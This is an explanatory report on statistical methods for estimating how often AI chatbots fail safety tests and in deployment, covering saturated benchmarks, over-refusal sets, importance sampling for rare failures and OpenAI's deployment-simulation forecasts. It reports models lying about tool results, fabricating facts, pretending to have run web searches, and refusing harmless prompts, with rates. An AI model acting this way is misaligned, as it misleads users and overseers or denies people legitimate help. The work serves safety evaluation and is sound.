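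One possible explanation is that the newer models saw the published scenario during training and learned to continue it as written. The evidence for this is incomplete. Rewordings of about the same length as the original also raised the failure rate, so length or detail may explain part of the effect. Whatever the cause, testing several wordings of each scenario, some of them unpublished, would give a better estimate than running one wording repeatedly.

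### Saturated sets and their replacements

A test set is saturated when current models pass almost all of it. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 includes a jailbreak test on which the model's reasoning version passed 99.5% to 99.9% of prompts in each of four categories. To detect a mitigation that halved a 0.5% failure rate, an evaluator would need about 9,400 prompts for each version of the model, with and without the mitigation. Before GPT-5.4, OpenAI replaced this test with a harder one in which the attacker adapts over several messages.

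OpenAI had already replaced its standard test of disallowed content with Production Benchmarks, which uses realistic conversations in several languages and with many exchanges. OpenAI built the new set around cases in which its existing models "were not yet giving ideal responses". It warns that the error rates therefore do not represent average traffic, and for GPT-5.4 Thinking it added a separate estimate from representative conversations. The harder set did detect statistically significant improvements over the previous model on self-harm and nonviolent illegal activity.

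Scores can also get stuck near the unsafe end of the scale, sometimes because of the scorer rather than the prompts. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) collected replies from 13 open models to the prompts in five safety sets, then graded every reply with each set's scorer (a judge with its grading instructions). The ForbiddenQuestions scorer marked 97.4% of the replies to its own set's prompts as unsafe, because it counted almost any answer as unsafe. The other four scorers marked between 12% and 45% of the same replies as unsafe. A mitigation that made the answers much safer could have had almost no effect on the original score.

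Changing the scorer moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did. The median standard deviation was 15.5 percentage points when the scorer changed and 9.9 when the prompts changed. The pattern held for 8 of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call it suggestive because their sample was small. Scorers disagreed most about replies to prompts that the designers had selected for toxic wording, and least about replies to requests selected for having specific, checkable answers.

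The safest and least safe models kept their ranks under nearly every combination, while one model in the middle, fine-tuned for finance, moved nine places. Two versions of a model that differ by one mitigation are likely to score close together, as the models in the middle did. An evaluator comparing them should use the same prompts and scorer for both, then check the result with a second scorer.

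### Regression to the mean in sets built from failures

Collecting an old model's failures is a quick way to build a hard test set, but the set can show an improvement when the model hasn't changed. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of failing on each of 1,000 prompts. An evaluator runs it once and keeps the roughly 100 prompts on which it failed. If the same model answers those prompts again, it will fail on about 10. This apparent 90% improvement is an example of regression to the mean.

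The size of the effect depends on how much the prompts differ. A prompt with failure probability p enters the set with probability p and then fails again with probability p, so the expected failure rate on a fresh run is:

average of p² over all prompts / average of p over all prompts

The table applies this to three groups of 1,000 invented prompts. Each group has an overall failure rate of 10%, so the evaluator expects to keep 100 prompts from each.

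| Original prompts | Failures in the run used for selection | Expected failures, same model, fresh run | Expected failures after a mitigation that halves every rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All fail 10% of the time | 100 | 10 | 5 |
| 100 fail 55% of the time, 900 fail 5% | 100 | 32.5 | 16.25 |
| 100 always fail, 900 never do | 100 | 100 | 50 |

Comparing the last column with the 100 original failures would give reductions of 95%, 84% and 50% for the same mitigation, and only the 50% figure is right. Real test sets probably resemble the middle row most, since models refuse some prompts on one run and answer them on the next.

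A judge's random mistakes add to the problem. In the invented company's traffic, fewer than a third of the judge's flags were real failures, so a challenge set built from unchecked flags would consist mostly of prompts that the old model had handled well.

The simplest remedy is to use one run to select the prompts and fresh runs of both versions to score them. In every row of the table, the old model's fresh result is twice the new model's, so the evaluator finds the correct reduction of 50%. Selecting prompts that failed in several runs also makes the set harder, but the evaluator still has to exclude those runs from the scores.

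Fresh runs remove luck from the comparison, but the set still consists of prompts selected for the old model's particular weaknesses. Suppose the old and new models each always fail on 100 of the 1,000 prompts, with only 10 of those failures in common. The two are equally safe on the full set. On a set built from the old model's failures, however, the old model fails 100 times and the new one 10 times, however often the evaluator reruns them. A set built from both models' failures would contain 190 prompts, and each model would fail on 100 of them.

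Choosing prompts by topic avoids both problems. For example, the evaluator includes every sampled conversation with signs of self-harm, whether or not the old model handled it well. The evaluator must label more conversations to find each failure, but the selection no longer favors either version of the model, and the evaluator can still weight the results to match traffic.

OpenAI's test for gender stereotypes compares replies to users with typically male and typically female names, using more than 600 prompts chosen because they had produced high rates of bias in GPT-4o-mini. OpenAI describes these prompts as about ten times harder than ordinary traffic and divides each new model's score by ten to estimate bias in typical use. Selecting prompts by their rates of bias should reduce the role of luck, but the fixed divisor can be wrong for a new model. Suppose the old model showed bias on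 10% of the set and 1% of traffic. If a new model with different weaknesses showed bias on 3% of the set and still on 1% of traffic, dividing by ten would give an estimate of 0.3%. OpenAI could check the divisor only by measuring each new model on ordinary traffic, and it would then have a direct measure of bias in typical use and not need the divisor.

Using several models to select prompts makes the set depend less on the quirks of any one model. Gehman and colleagues marked 1,225 of their prompts as challenging because each had drawn at least one extremely toxic continuation from each of the five models they tested. A sixth model would still have an advantage, because its own chance failures did not affect which prompts were chosen. Gehman and colleagues also found that many of the challenging prompts were toxic themselves, and that the innocent-looking ones often contained an opening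 quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase. An evaluator could use features like these to choose new prompts without looking at any model's results.

### Harmless prompts that look harmful

Sets for measuring over-refusal need hard cases too, because models seldom refuse ordinary benign prompts. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) reports tests of jailbreak defenses in which two of the defenses refused fewer than 1% of standard questions on science, mathematics and programming. On harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, the refusal rate was 12.2% without a defense, but 20.6% and 28.3% with these two. An evaluator who used only the standard questions would have missed this side effect.

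Those look-alike prompts came from *XSTest* (2023), which attributes such refusals to models' oversensitivity to certain words. *CourtGuard* (2026) explains that XSTest pairs safe prompts containing an alarming word, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill a computer process, with unsafe prompts that use similar words. A model that reacts only to the word will treat both prompts in a pair alike.

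The pairs show whether a mitigation has made a model better at recognizing harm or just more cautious. Suppose a mitigation raises refusals of the harmful prompts from 80% to 95%, and refusals of their harmless counterparts from 5% to 20%. The gap is 75 percentage points both before and after, so the model refuses more often but is no better at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones. If refusals of the harmless prompts had stayed at 5%, the gap would have grown to 90 points.

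XSTest has only 250 harmless prompts, according to *TERM* (2026), which also uses OKTest, a similar set of 300. A refusal rate of 12% on 250 prompts has a 95% confidence interval of about plus or minus four percentage points. The best defense in *Beyond the Prompt* raised refusals by 3.3 points, a difference that is barely detectable with so few prompts, even with a paired test.

*OR-Bench* (2024) is much larger, with 80,000 prompts that models might wrongly refuse, a harder subset of 1,000, and 600 toxic prompts to catch models that answer everything. But language models generated the prompts, and some are ambiguous. Beyer and colleagues cite a request for help writing an email that resembles a phishing attempt, supposedly to understand the warning signs. Some developers' rules would forbid an answer, so a refusal isn't clearly a mistake. Beyer and colleagues consider XSTest's prompts less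 ambiguous but repetitive, and suggest extending it or using the 1,306 similar examples in CoCoNot, a newer set.

Recent studies often report low error rates on XSTest's safe prompts. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that its guard model, a separate program that screens prompts, wrongly flagged 4.8% of them. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), a large audit of model behavior, Llama-3-8B refused 4.22% and Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.44%.

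These rates do not carry over from one look-alike set to another. The same audit found that several models refused much more often on XSTest than on OR-Bench, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite earlier work in which one model's refusal rate ranged from 13% to 58% across over-refusal sets.

Model judges are also better at identifying over-refusal than compliance with harmful requests. In the audit, the correlation between two judges' results was 0.99 for over-refusal but only 0.36 for compliance. When people can check only some of the labels on a paired set, they should spend most of their time on replies to the harmful prompts.

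## What laboratory experiments show about very rare failures

Evaluators usually collect one reply per prompt, so they can't tell whether failures are concentrated in some prompts or spread across all of them. Before the safeguard, the invented chatbot fails on 20% of high-risk prompts. It might fail every time on a fifth of those prompts, or a fifth of the time on all of them, and collecting one reply per prompt would give about the same failure rate in either case.

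The failure rate in a population of prompts is the average of each prompt's chance of causing a failure. It can be low because few prompts are dangerous or because dangerous prompts seldom cause failures. Oversampling dangerous prompts solves only the first problem. If each of 1,000 dangerous prompts causes a failure once in 10,000 replies, an evaluator who tests each prompt once has about a 90% chance of seeing no failures.

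Very rare failures still matter in a widely used product. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites over 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, a failure that occurred once in a million replies would happen 2,500 times a day.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much harmful behavior a test can miss when it checks only one reply per question. They put 313 harmful questions from StrongREJECT, a public safety test set, to five open models trained to refuse such requests, without using any jailbreaks. They first collected the reply each model gives when it always picks the most likely next token, then 10,000 randomly sampled replies to each question at temperature 1. A judge model scored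 every reply on a five-point scale, and they counted the top two scores as harmful.

| Model | Questions with a harmful reply, one reply each | Questions with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the count rose from 5 questions to about 232. With few replies per question, Llama-3.1-8B answered fewer questions harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B, but after about 1,000 replies per question it answered more of them harmfully.

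A question counts toward the figures in the last column if it causes at least one failure, as in the toxicity tests by Gehman and colleagues, so these figures are not failure rates. A question that causes an average of one failure in 10,000 replies has a 63% chance of being counted, and one that causes 5,000 failures is counted only once. This makes the measure a poor way to test a mitigation. If a mitigation lowered a question's failure probability from 10% to 0.1%, 10,000 replies would still almost certainly include a failure, so the count would stay the same.

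The judge's mistakes also accumulate over so many replies. If it wrongly flagged one safe reply in 10,000, about 63% of questions with only safe replies would appear to have a harmful one. The result for Olmo-3-7B suggests that false flags had a smaller effect than this. If the judge made mistakes equally often on every question and model, false flags could account for at most 17.9% of questions, far below Llama's 74%. But judges can make more mistakes on one model's replies than on another's, so this check is rough.

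### Drawing replies from a failure-prone version

Collecting 10,000 replies to every question is expensive, so Angell and colleagues also tested importance sampling. They draw replies from a version of the model that they have altered to fail more often, then weight each reply to correct for the alteration:

estimated failure probability = (1/k) × sum, over the k replies, of h × p/q

Here h is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, p is the original model's probability of writing that exact reply, and q is the altered version's probability of writing it. This is the Hansen-Hurwitz estimator with h × p as the quantity summed and q as the selection probability, so it is unbiased.

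Suppose the original model can write only two harmful replies to a prompt, A and B, and fails once in 10,000 times overall.

| Reply | Original model (p) | Altered version (q) | Weight (p/q) | Expected number in 500 draws |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful reply A | 0.00008 | 0.1 | 0.0008 | 50 |
| Harmful reply B | 0.00002 | 0.1 | 0.0002 | 50 |
| All safe replies | 0.9999 | 0.8 | not needed | 400 |

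The estimate is (50 × 0.0008 + 50 × 0.0002) / 500 = 0.0001, which is correct, and its relative standard error is about 11%. An evaluator would need about 860,000 replies from the original model to be as precise. With 500 replies, the evaluator would have a 95% chance of seeing no failures.

In practice, the savings are much smaller because a model can write many different harmful replies, and their weights vary widely. Small differences between the two models compound over a reply. If the original model's probability is 5% higher than the altered version's on each of 100 tokens, the weight is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 130. A few replies with large weights can then dominate the estimate.

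The best altered version would produce only failures, in the same proportions as the original model. Every weight would then equal the failure probability, so a single reply would give the exact answer. Nobody can build that version without already knowing the failure probability, so Angell and colleagues prepared a range of altered versions and used a tenth of the questions to choose the one closest to the ideal. A stronger alteration produces more failures, but it also makes the replies less like the original model's, so the weights vary more.

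With 1,000 replies per question, importance sampling gave estimates that generally agreed with those from plain sampling with 10,000. Overall, the researchers report that it matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. They also tested sycophancy and made-up facts, using 20 harmless but leading questions for each. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling for every number of replies, and its advantage was larger when failures were rarer.

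Their check provides little evidence about the smallest probabilities because they left out questions on which plain sampling found no failures. By the rule of three, such a question could still have a failure probability as high as 0.03%. For one question put to Phi-4, they estimate a probability of 5 in a trillion, which is too low to confirm with any feasible number of plain replies.

Needing only a tenth as many replies would still help an evaluator compare two versions of a model. Suppose a mitigation lowers a prompt's failure probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. Detecting the change with ordinary sampling takes about 10,600 replies per version, by the formula for comparing two proportions. If importance sampling reduced the number as much as it did in the tests, 530 to 1,060 would be enough. However, the evaluator would have to prepare a separate failure-prone version of each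 model, because further training changes the probabilities of a model's replies. If the failure-prone version prepared for the new model matched it poorly, the result could look like an improvement.

### When the weights go wrong

Importance sampling works only if the altered version produces every kind of failure the original model does, often enough to appear in the sample. Suppose the original model fails on a prompt in two ways, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000. The altered version fails in the first way 20% of the time but in the second only once in a million. In almost every run of 500 replies, the evaluator would see only the first kind and report about half the true risk, with narrow error bars. A single failure of the second kind would have a weight of 100 and raise the estimate to about 20%, which is 1,000 times the true value. The company that labeled only 100 benign replies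 had the same problem.

Drawing a tenth of the replies from the original model would keep every weight below 10. One failure of the second kind would then raise the estimate to about 2% rather than 20%, but most runs would still contain no such failure. Angell and colleagues instead blend the two models' probabilities at each token. This keeps every reply possible, but it does not limit the weight of a long reply in the same way.

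Liu and colleagues tested what happens when evaluators widen the definition of a failure after collecting replies. They had a small model continue a children's story and used a classifier to score each reply for toxicity. At the original threshold, Angell and colleagues' method gave an estimate within 3.2% of the reference value. When they lowered the threshold and reused the same replies, the estimate was 58% too low. An evaluator who adds a new type of harm to a policy should therefore collect new replies instead of regrading the old ones.

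In another test with the same small model, the probability of a toxic continuation was about 1.2 in 100,000. Liu and colleagues ran the method 40 times, with 14,336 replies each time. About 45% of the replies were toxic, but the weights varied so much that the standard deviation of the estimates was three times the true probability, compared with 2.4 times for plain sampling by the usual formula. Frequent failures in the sample therefore don't guarantee a precise estimate.

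They also ran the method on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 replies per run. Its average over five runs was off by 31% for disinformation, 44% for hate and harassment, and 129% for illegal goods. These results are weak evidence against the method, because the altered version was meant to fail more often than the original model but failed less often on the first two topics (2.3% of replies versus 2.6% for disinformation, and 1.9% versus 3.8% for hate and harassment). They do show that the method's accuracy depends heavily on choosing a good altered version.

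Liu and colleagues propose a method that uses only the original model. The model writes many replies at once, and the evaluator pauses it at intervals to sort the unfinished replies by how likely they seem to end in a failure. Suppose 98 of 100 unfinished replies look safe and two look risky. The evaluator randomly keeps 50 of the safe ones, replaces the two risky ones with 50 copies in total, and lets the model continue all 100. Each group keeps its original share of the total weight, so a safe reply now counts as 0.98/50 and a risky one as 0.02/50. If five of the risky replies end in failures and none of the safe ones do, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%. This method applies oversampling to unfinished replies, and its estimate stays unbiased even if the sorting is poor.

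On the same three topics, the best form of this method had errors of 14%, 16% and 26%. Plain sampling with the same number of replies would have had standard errors of about 9%, 7% and 28%, so neither special method was worth using at these failure rates. In the story test, where failures were far rarer, the best form needed about half as many replies as plain sampling.

### Estimating how often a rare prompt occurs

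Evaluators can apply importance sampling to prompts as well as replies. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, did this with very small models of one, two and four layers. The models always picked the most likely next token, so the prompt alone determined whether a rare output appeared. They generated prompts using simple rules, such as picking random English words, and estimated how often the model's next token would be a particular rare one.

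To learn the true probabilities, the researchers ran each model on about 4.3 billion random prompts of each type. They chose target tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and limited each estimation method to about 65,500 model runs. Two methods searched for prompts that produced the target, then weighted those prompts by how likely they were to occur. Two others fitted a distribution to the model's internal activity or output scores and extrapolated to the rare output, so they did not need to find an example of it.

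The two searching methods did best, but their estimates were still rough. Wu and Hilton scored each estimate with a loss that depends on the ratio of the true probability to the estimate:

loss = true/estimate − ln(true/estimate) − 1

A perfect estimate has a loss of zero. The best method had an average loss of 1.48 on the four-layer model, the same as overestimating every probability by a factor of about 11 or underestimating it by a factor of nearly four. The best constant guess had an average loss of 2.62. Before scoring, Wu and Hilton also adjusted each method's estimates using other tokens' true probabilities, which an evaluator of a real product would not have.

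Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that these searches often find no prompt that produces the rarest targets, and so estimate a probability of exactly zero. Such a zero means only that the search failed. Their method works on the model's internal activity and breaks a very rare event into a chain of less rare ones. For example, six steps that each have a 1 in 10 chance give a probability of one in a million. The method generally did better than the strongest earlier method of this kind when they penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally. When they penalized underestimates much more, the earlier method could do better because it tended to overestimate. An evaluator who fears missing a catastrophic failure might reasonably prefer the earlier method.

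Transluce also searches for prompts. It trains AI agents to write realistic ones that bring out a given behavior and has proposed a lower bound on how often and how strongly the behavior occurs, according to 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*. A lower bound can show that a behavior is common enough to worry about, but not that a mitigation worked, because the bound may also fall if the agents get worse at finding the behavior.

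### Forecasting the worst prompts in a larger deployment

An evaluation set of 1,000 prompts is unlikely to include the most dangerous of the next 100,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, to forecast how dangerous that prompt will be. They estimate each evaluation prompt's failure probability p and convert it to a score:

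score = −ln(−ln p)

A higher score means a more dangerous prompt. They take the ten highest scores and note, for each one, what share of all the prompts scored at least as high. They then fit a straight line:

ln(share) = a × score + b

Jones and colleagues forecast the worst prompt among n by extending the line to a share of 1/n and converting the score back to a probability. The line is straight if the highest scores follow a Gumbel distribution, one of three forms that the maximum of a large sample can approach. The researchers assume this form and check whether it fits.

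Suppose the most dangerous 1% of evaluation prompts each have a failure probability p of at least 0.01%, and the most dangerous 0.1% each have one of at least 0.1%. Between these two thresholds, −ln p is multiplied by 0.75, falling from 9.21 to 6.91. Extending the straight line multiplies −ln p by 0.75 for each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, giving 5.18 for 10,000 prompts and 3.89 for 100,000. The forecast failure probability of the worst prompt is therefore 0.56% among 10,000 prompts and 2.1% among 100,000.

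Jones and colleagues tested this kind of forecast on Claude models with requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, another model wrote 100,000 prompts, and they used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most tests they measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which they could calculate without sampling replies. This probability understates the risk because a model can give the same information in many other words.

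The forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. With 1,000 evaluation prompts, the typical error was a factor of 16 to 29. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, so the rest must have missed by more than a hundredfold on average. The method underestimated the risk, which gives false reassurance, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

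A smaller test came closer to real use. Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts and counted a reply as a failure if it contained a key term. Their forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, compared with a factor of 3 for the assumption that the worst evaluation prompt would remain the worst. Some of this accuracy comes from the cases they chose, because the worst prompts often produced failures more than half the time, and a probability that high can't rise much further.

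The same study shows that a deployment can be risky even if no single prompt is. If 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, the expected number of failures is ten. When Jones and colleagues used 1,000 evaluation prompts to forecast the chance of at least one failure in a deployment, their forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 20.

Each forecast depends on only ten prompts, so a few unusual ones can change it considerably. Jones and colleagues assume that deployment prompts come from the same source as the evaluation prompts. They acknowledge that attackers adapt to a model and that users take it into new settings, but they tested neither case. Their largest deployments were tiny compared with billions of messages a day.

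Angell and colleagues suggest replacing the single harmful sentence with their own estimates of failure probability. They tested a related forecast on 7,725 rewritten questions, using 30% to predict the risk in the other 70%, and found good agreement. But they split the questions at random, so wordings of the same question could appear in both parts. Predicting the risk of questions on new topics would be harder.

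### Why a precise risk per prompt is not a prevalence

Those rewritten questions also show that a precise estimate for one wording may reveal little about other wordings. Angell and colleagues asked Grok-3 to reword 309 of the harmful questions in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model being tested. The rewording often changed the failure probability by several orders of magnitude. For one question, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated failure probability rose from about 1 in 8 million with the original wording to 28% with the worst of the 25 rewordings.

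Some of this increase is regression to the mean, since 28% is the highest of 25 estimates, but much of it remained when Angell and colleagues drew 100 new replies to each of 100 questions. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful reply to 11% of the original wordings and 61% of the worst rewrites. For Phi-4, the share rose from 5% to 31%.

A sample of prompts can give the wrong prevalence even if the failure probability of each prompt is measured exactly. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 causes a failure half the time, and the rest cause a failure once in a million replies. The prevalence is then about 5.1 failures per 100,000 replies. A random sample of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none of the dangerous prompts. An evaluator with such a sample would report 0.1 failures per 100,000 replies, about 50 times too low.

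When prompts are plentiful and the evaluator can judge only a fixed number of replies, the average failure rate is better estimated from one reply to each of many prompts. Suppose the invented company can judge 10,000 replies to high-risk prompts. If one prompt in five always fails, 100 replies to each of 100 prompts give a standard error of 4 percentage points, while one reply to each of 10,000 prompts gives 0.4 points. If every prompt instead fails a fifth of the time, both plans give 0.4 points. Repeated replies are useful when the evaluator has few suitable prompts or needs to know whether a mitigation has made a severe failure rarer on particular prompts.

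A company could combine the two kinds of sampling. It would draw prompts from real conversations, each with a known probability of selection, use importance sampling to estimate each prompt's risk, and average the estimates using the prompts' sampling weights. Angell and colleagues say that estimating failure rates for realistic everyday prompts would be an extremely valuable extension, but did not attempt it. At 500 replies per prompt, the judge would have to grade 5 million replies for a sample of 10,000 prompts.

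The method of Angell and colleagues requires access to a model's internals as well as its output probabilities, so few outside evaluators could use it on a commercial model. Angell and colleagues also tested it only on single questions and on models that do not reason before answering. In a long conversation, the weights for all the replies multiply together, and the evaluator also needs a simulated user to write the next message. A safeguard outside the model, such as a separate program that blocks some replies, is easier to include because the evaluator can keep the same weights and count as failures only the harmful replies that get through.

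## How well test results predict failures in deployed chatbots

A company can check whether a safety test predicted real failures only by releasing the model and measuring those failures in ordinary use. Williams and colleagues did this at OpenAI with a method they call deployment simulation. Before the release, they replayed random ChatGPT conversations with the new model and used a judge to grade its replies, which gave them a forecast of each failure rate. After the release, the same judge graded a random sample of the model's real replies, and they compared the two rates.

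### The data and the preregistered forecasts

The study covers four releases of ChatGPT's reasoning models, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. It uses about 1.3 million conversations, with 700,000 from two weeks of GPT-5.4's use and about 200,000 from each earlier model. Williams and colleagues included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, employees, business accounts, programming tools and conversations with file attachments. People may prefer temporary chats for sensitive subjects, so crisis conversations could be rarer in the sample than in ChatGPT use overall.

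The judge, GPT-5 Thinking, checked the last reply of each conversation for 20 kinds of failure. Eleven were disallowed content, such as unsafe help with self-harm or replies that reinforce a delusion, and the other nine were misbehavior, such as inventing facts or lying about a tool's results.

The same judge graded both the simulated and the real replies, so a close match shows only that OpenAI could predict how often the judge would flag replies. GPT-5.4's measured rate for self-harm was 3.7 per 100,000 replies. If the judge wrongly flagged two good replies in every 100,000, those mistakes would make up more than half of that rate, and the forecast would contain the same error.

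For GPT-5.4, the researchers preregistered the study, filing their forecasts and statistical tests in a public archive before looking at the results. They first filed on March 6, 2026, around the time of the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on April 20, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They therefore made the final forecasts after the release but before seeing the results. They made the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 forecasts retrospectively.

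### Random conversations against challenge prompts

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's challenging prompts, which come from conversations that earlier models handled badly. Scores on these prompts are available for nine of the content categories across three changes of model, which gives 27 cases in which to predict whether a failure would become more or less common.

In 13 of the 27 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of them and the challenge prompts in 7. In the other 14 cases, the simulation was right 8 times and the challenge prompts 9 times, so neither did much better than chance. Some of those changes were too small to matter, such as the drop in the self-harm rate from 5.6 to 5.5 per 100,000 between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

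The table shows five of the 27 cases. The last two columns give failures per 100,000 replies.

| Category | Models | Failure rate on challenge prompts | Simulated rate | Rate in real use |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Violent wrongdoing | GPT-5 to 5.1 | 1.8% to 4.1% | 26.1 to 14.3 | 35.2 to 19.7 |
| Hate | GPT-5.1 to 5.2 | 15.9% to 2.1% | 37.9 to 27.6 | 38.0 to 17.8 |
| Sexual content | GPT-5.1 to 5.2 | 6.6% to 3.9% | 56.2 to 37.8 | 53.0 to 88.7 |
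| Extremism | GPT-5.2 to 5.4 | 0.0% to 0.0% | 0.8 to 1.3 | 0.8 to 4.6 |
| Nonviolent wrongdoing | GPT-5.2 to 5.4 | 7.7% to 0.0% | 19.7 to 12.0 | 13.2 to 11.4 |

In the last row, both methods correctly predicted a fall, but anyone who saw only the challenge prompts would have concluded that the problem had disappeared. In real use, the rate fell by just 14%. The challenge prompts also overstated the fall for hate, though less severely, at 87% compared with 53% in real use. Sets built from old models' failures tend to overstate improvement in this way. The simulation underestimated the fall for hate, predicting only 27%. Both methods wrongly predicted that disallowed sexual content would become rarer with GPT-5.2.

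Three of the six wrong predictions from the challenge prompts were about extremism. No model from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 failed on any of the extremism prompts, so the set predicted no change each time, and the researchers counted that as wrong. The set may be too small. Later models scored 0.925, 0.962 and 0.981 on it, which match 4, 2 and 1 failures on 53 prompts. If the set has 53 prompts, a model that fails on none of them could still have a true failure rate of up to 5.7%, by the rule of three.

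With extremism excluded, the simulation scores 9 out of 10 and the challenge prompts score 7 out of 10. Even with extremism included, the two methods differ in only five of the 13 cases. The simulation does better in all five, but an exact McNemar test gives p = 0.06, and the cases are not independent because the same categories recur across releases.

The researchers also tested how well each method predicted the actual rates for GPT-5.4. Scores on challenge prompts are not rates in real use, so they converted them by fitting a line for each category through the results of the three earlier models:

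ln(rate in use) = a × ln(failure rate on challenge prompts) + b

For nonviolent wrongdoing, a line fitted through three points gave a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000, about 16 times too low, while the simulation's forecast of 12.0 was almost exactly right. The simulation was more accurate in six of the nine categories. However, three points are a weak basis for a forecast, and a developer with only one earlier model could not fit a line at all.

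The one-sided p-value for this advantage was 0.135 with the March forecasts and 0.006 with the revised April forecasts. The researchers then found a mistake in their calculation for the challenge prompts, and correcting it raised the p-value to 0.047. Because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes, they write that the result should not count as confirmatory.

### Random conversations against the last release's rates

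A much simpler forecast is that each failure will be as common with the new model as with the old one. The data did not support the preregistered hypothesis that simulation would do better than this forecast over all 20 categories (p = 0.66).

The test scores each forecast with the binomial log loss, which is lower when the forecast makes the observed number of failures less surprising:

loss = −[K × ln(p) + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] / N

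Here p is the forecast rate, N is the number of real replies graded, and K is the number that failed. For each category, the researchers subtracted the simple forecast's loss from the simulation's loss, then averaged the differences. If the two methods were equally good, each difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative. The p-value is the share of all possible ways to assign plus and minus signs to the differences that give an average favoring the simulation at least as much as the real one did.

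This loss weights common failures far more heavily than rare ones. Misestimating a rate by the same factor adds about 87 times as much to the loss for fabricated facts as for self-harm, because fabricated facts were 87 times as common. A few frequent kinds of misbehavior therefore determined the result, as this selection of the GPT-5.4 forecasts shows (all rates are per 100,000 replies).

| Category | Rate in real use | Simulation's forecast | Previous model's rate |
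|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 127.2 | 267.7 |
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | 65.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | 11.0 |
| Emotional reliance | 32.1 | 10.6 | 12.6 |
| Mental health | 5.2 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Self-harm | 3.7 | 5.5 | 5.1 |

The simulation's large success with lying about tools almost exactly cancels its large error on fabricated facts. Most of the remaining loss comes from calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast for this behavior was 21 times too low.

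The last three rows are the categories closest to a crisis safeguard. In all three, the previous model's rate was the better forecast, but the margins for self-harm and mental health are too small to mean much. If the self-harm forecast used all 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations, it is based on about 11 failures, so its standard error is about 30%.

Williams and colleagues emphasize the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. In eight of them, the simulation was closer to the new rate than the previous rate was. But selecting these categories favors the simulation, because the previous rate is off by a factor of at least 1.5 in all of them. The previous rate was closer in six of the nine categories that changed less. Nobody knows before a release which categories will change, so an evaluator can't choose the better method for each one.

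Across 60 forecasts for three models, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and OpenAI reports that the median error was a factor of 1.5. These figures are less impressive than they sound, because some failures are always far more common than others. For the 20 GPT-5.4 categories, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 when the previous model's rates are used as the forecast. The median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both.

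Still, the previous rate can never warn of a change, which is what a developer most needs to know about a new model. A developer can use both sources by simulating the old and new models and applying the relative change to the old model's real rate:

forecast = old real rate × (new simulated rate / old simulated rate)

For harassment, the real rate with GPT-5.2 was 56.0, and the simulated rates were 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4. The adjusted forecast for GPT-5.4 is 54, much closer to the real rate of 63.4 than the direct forecast of 36.5. Across the nine content categories, the adjustment lowers the median error from about 1.5 to 1.25, although it improves only four of the forecasts. This calculation was made after the fact, so it needs testing on another release. OpenAI has since used part of the idea in its GPT-5.6 forecasts, comparing a simulation of the new model with a simulation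 of the old one so that faults common to both would cancel.

An evaluator testing a single mitigation should do the same. The study compared whole releases, which differ in many ways, so it can't show how well simulation measures the effect of one safeguard.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real product or because people send the new model different messages. Williams and colleagues separated these causes with an extra simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 answered conversations from its own traffic. For each category, this gives three rates:

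- A: GPT-5.4's rate in real use
- B: GPT-5.4's simulated rate on conversations from its own traffic
- C: GPT-5.4's simulated rate on conversations from GPT-5.2's traffic, which is the forecast

The gap between A and B is due to the simulated environment, because the conversations come from the same traffic. The gap between B and C is due to the change in conversations. The total error is the product of the two:

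C / A = (B / A) × (C / B)

The two errors can therefore cancel. If the simulation halved the estimated failure rate but using older conversations doubled it, the forecast would be right by luck.

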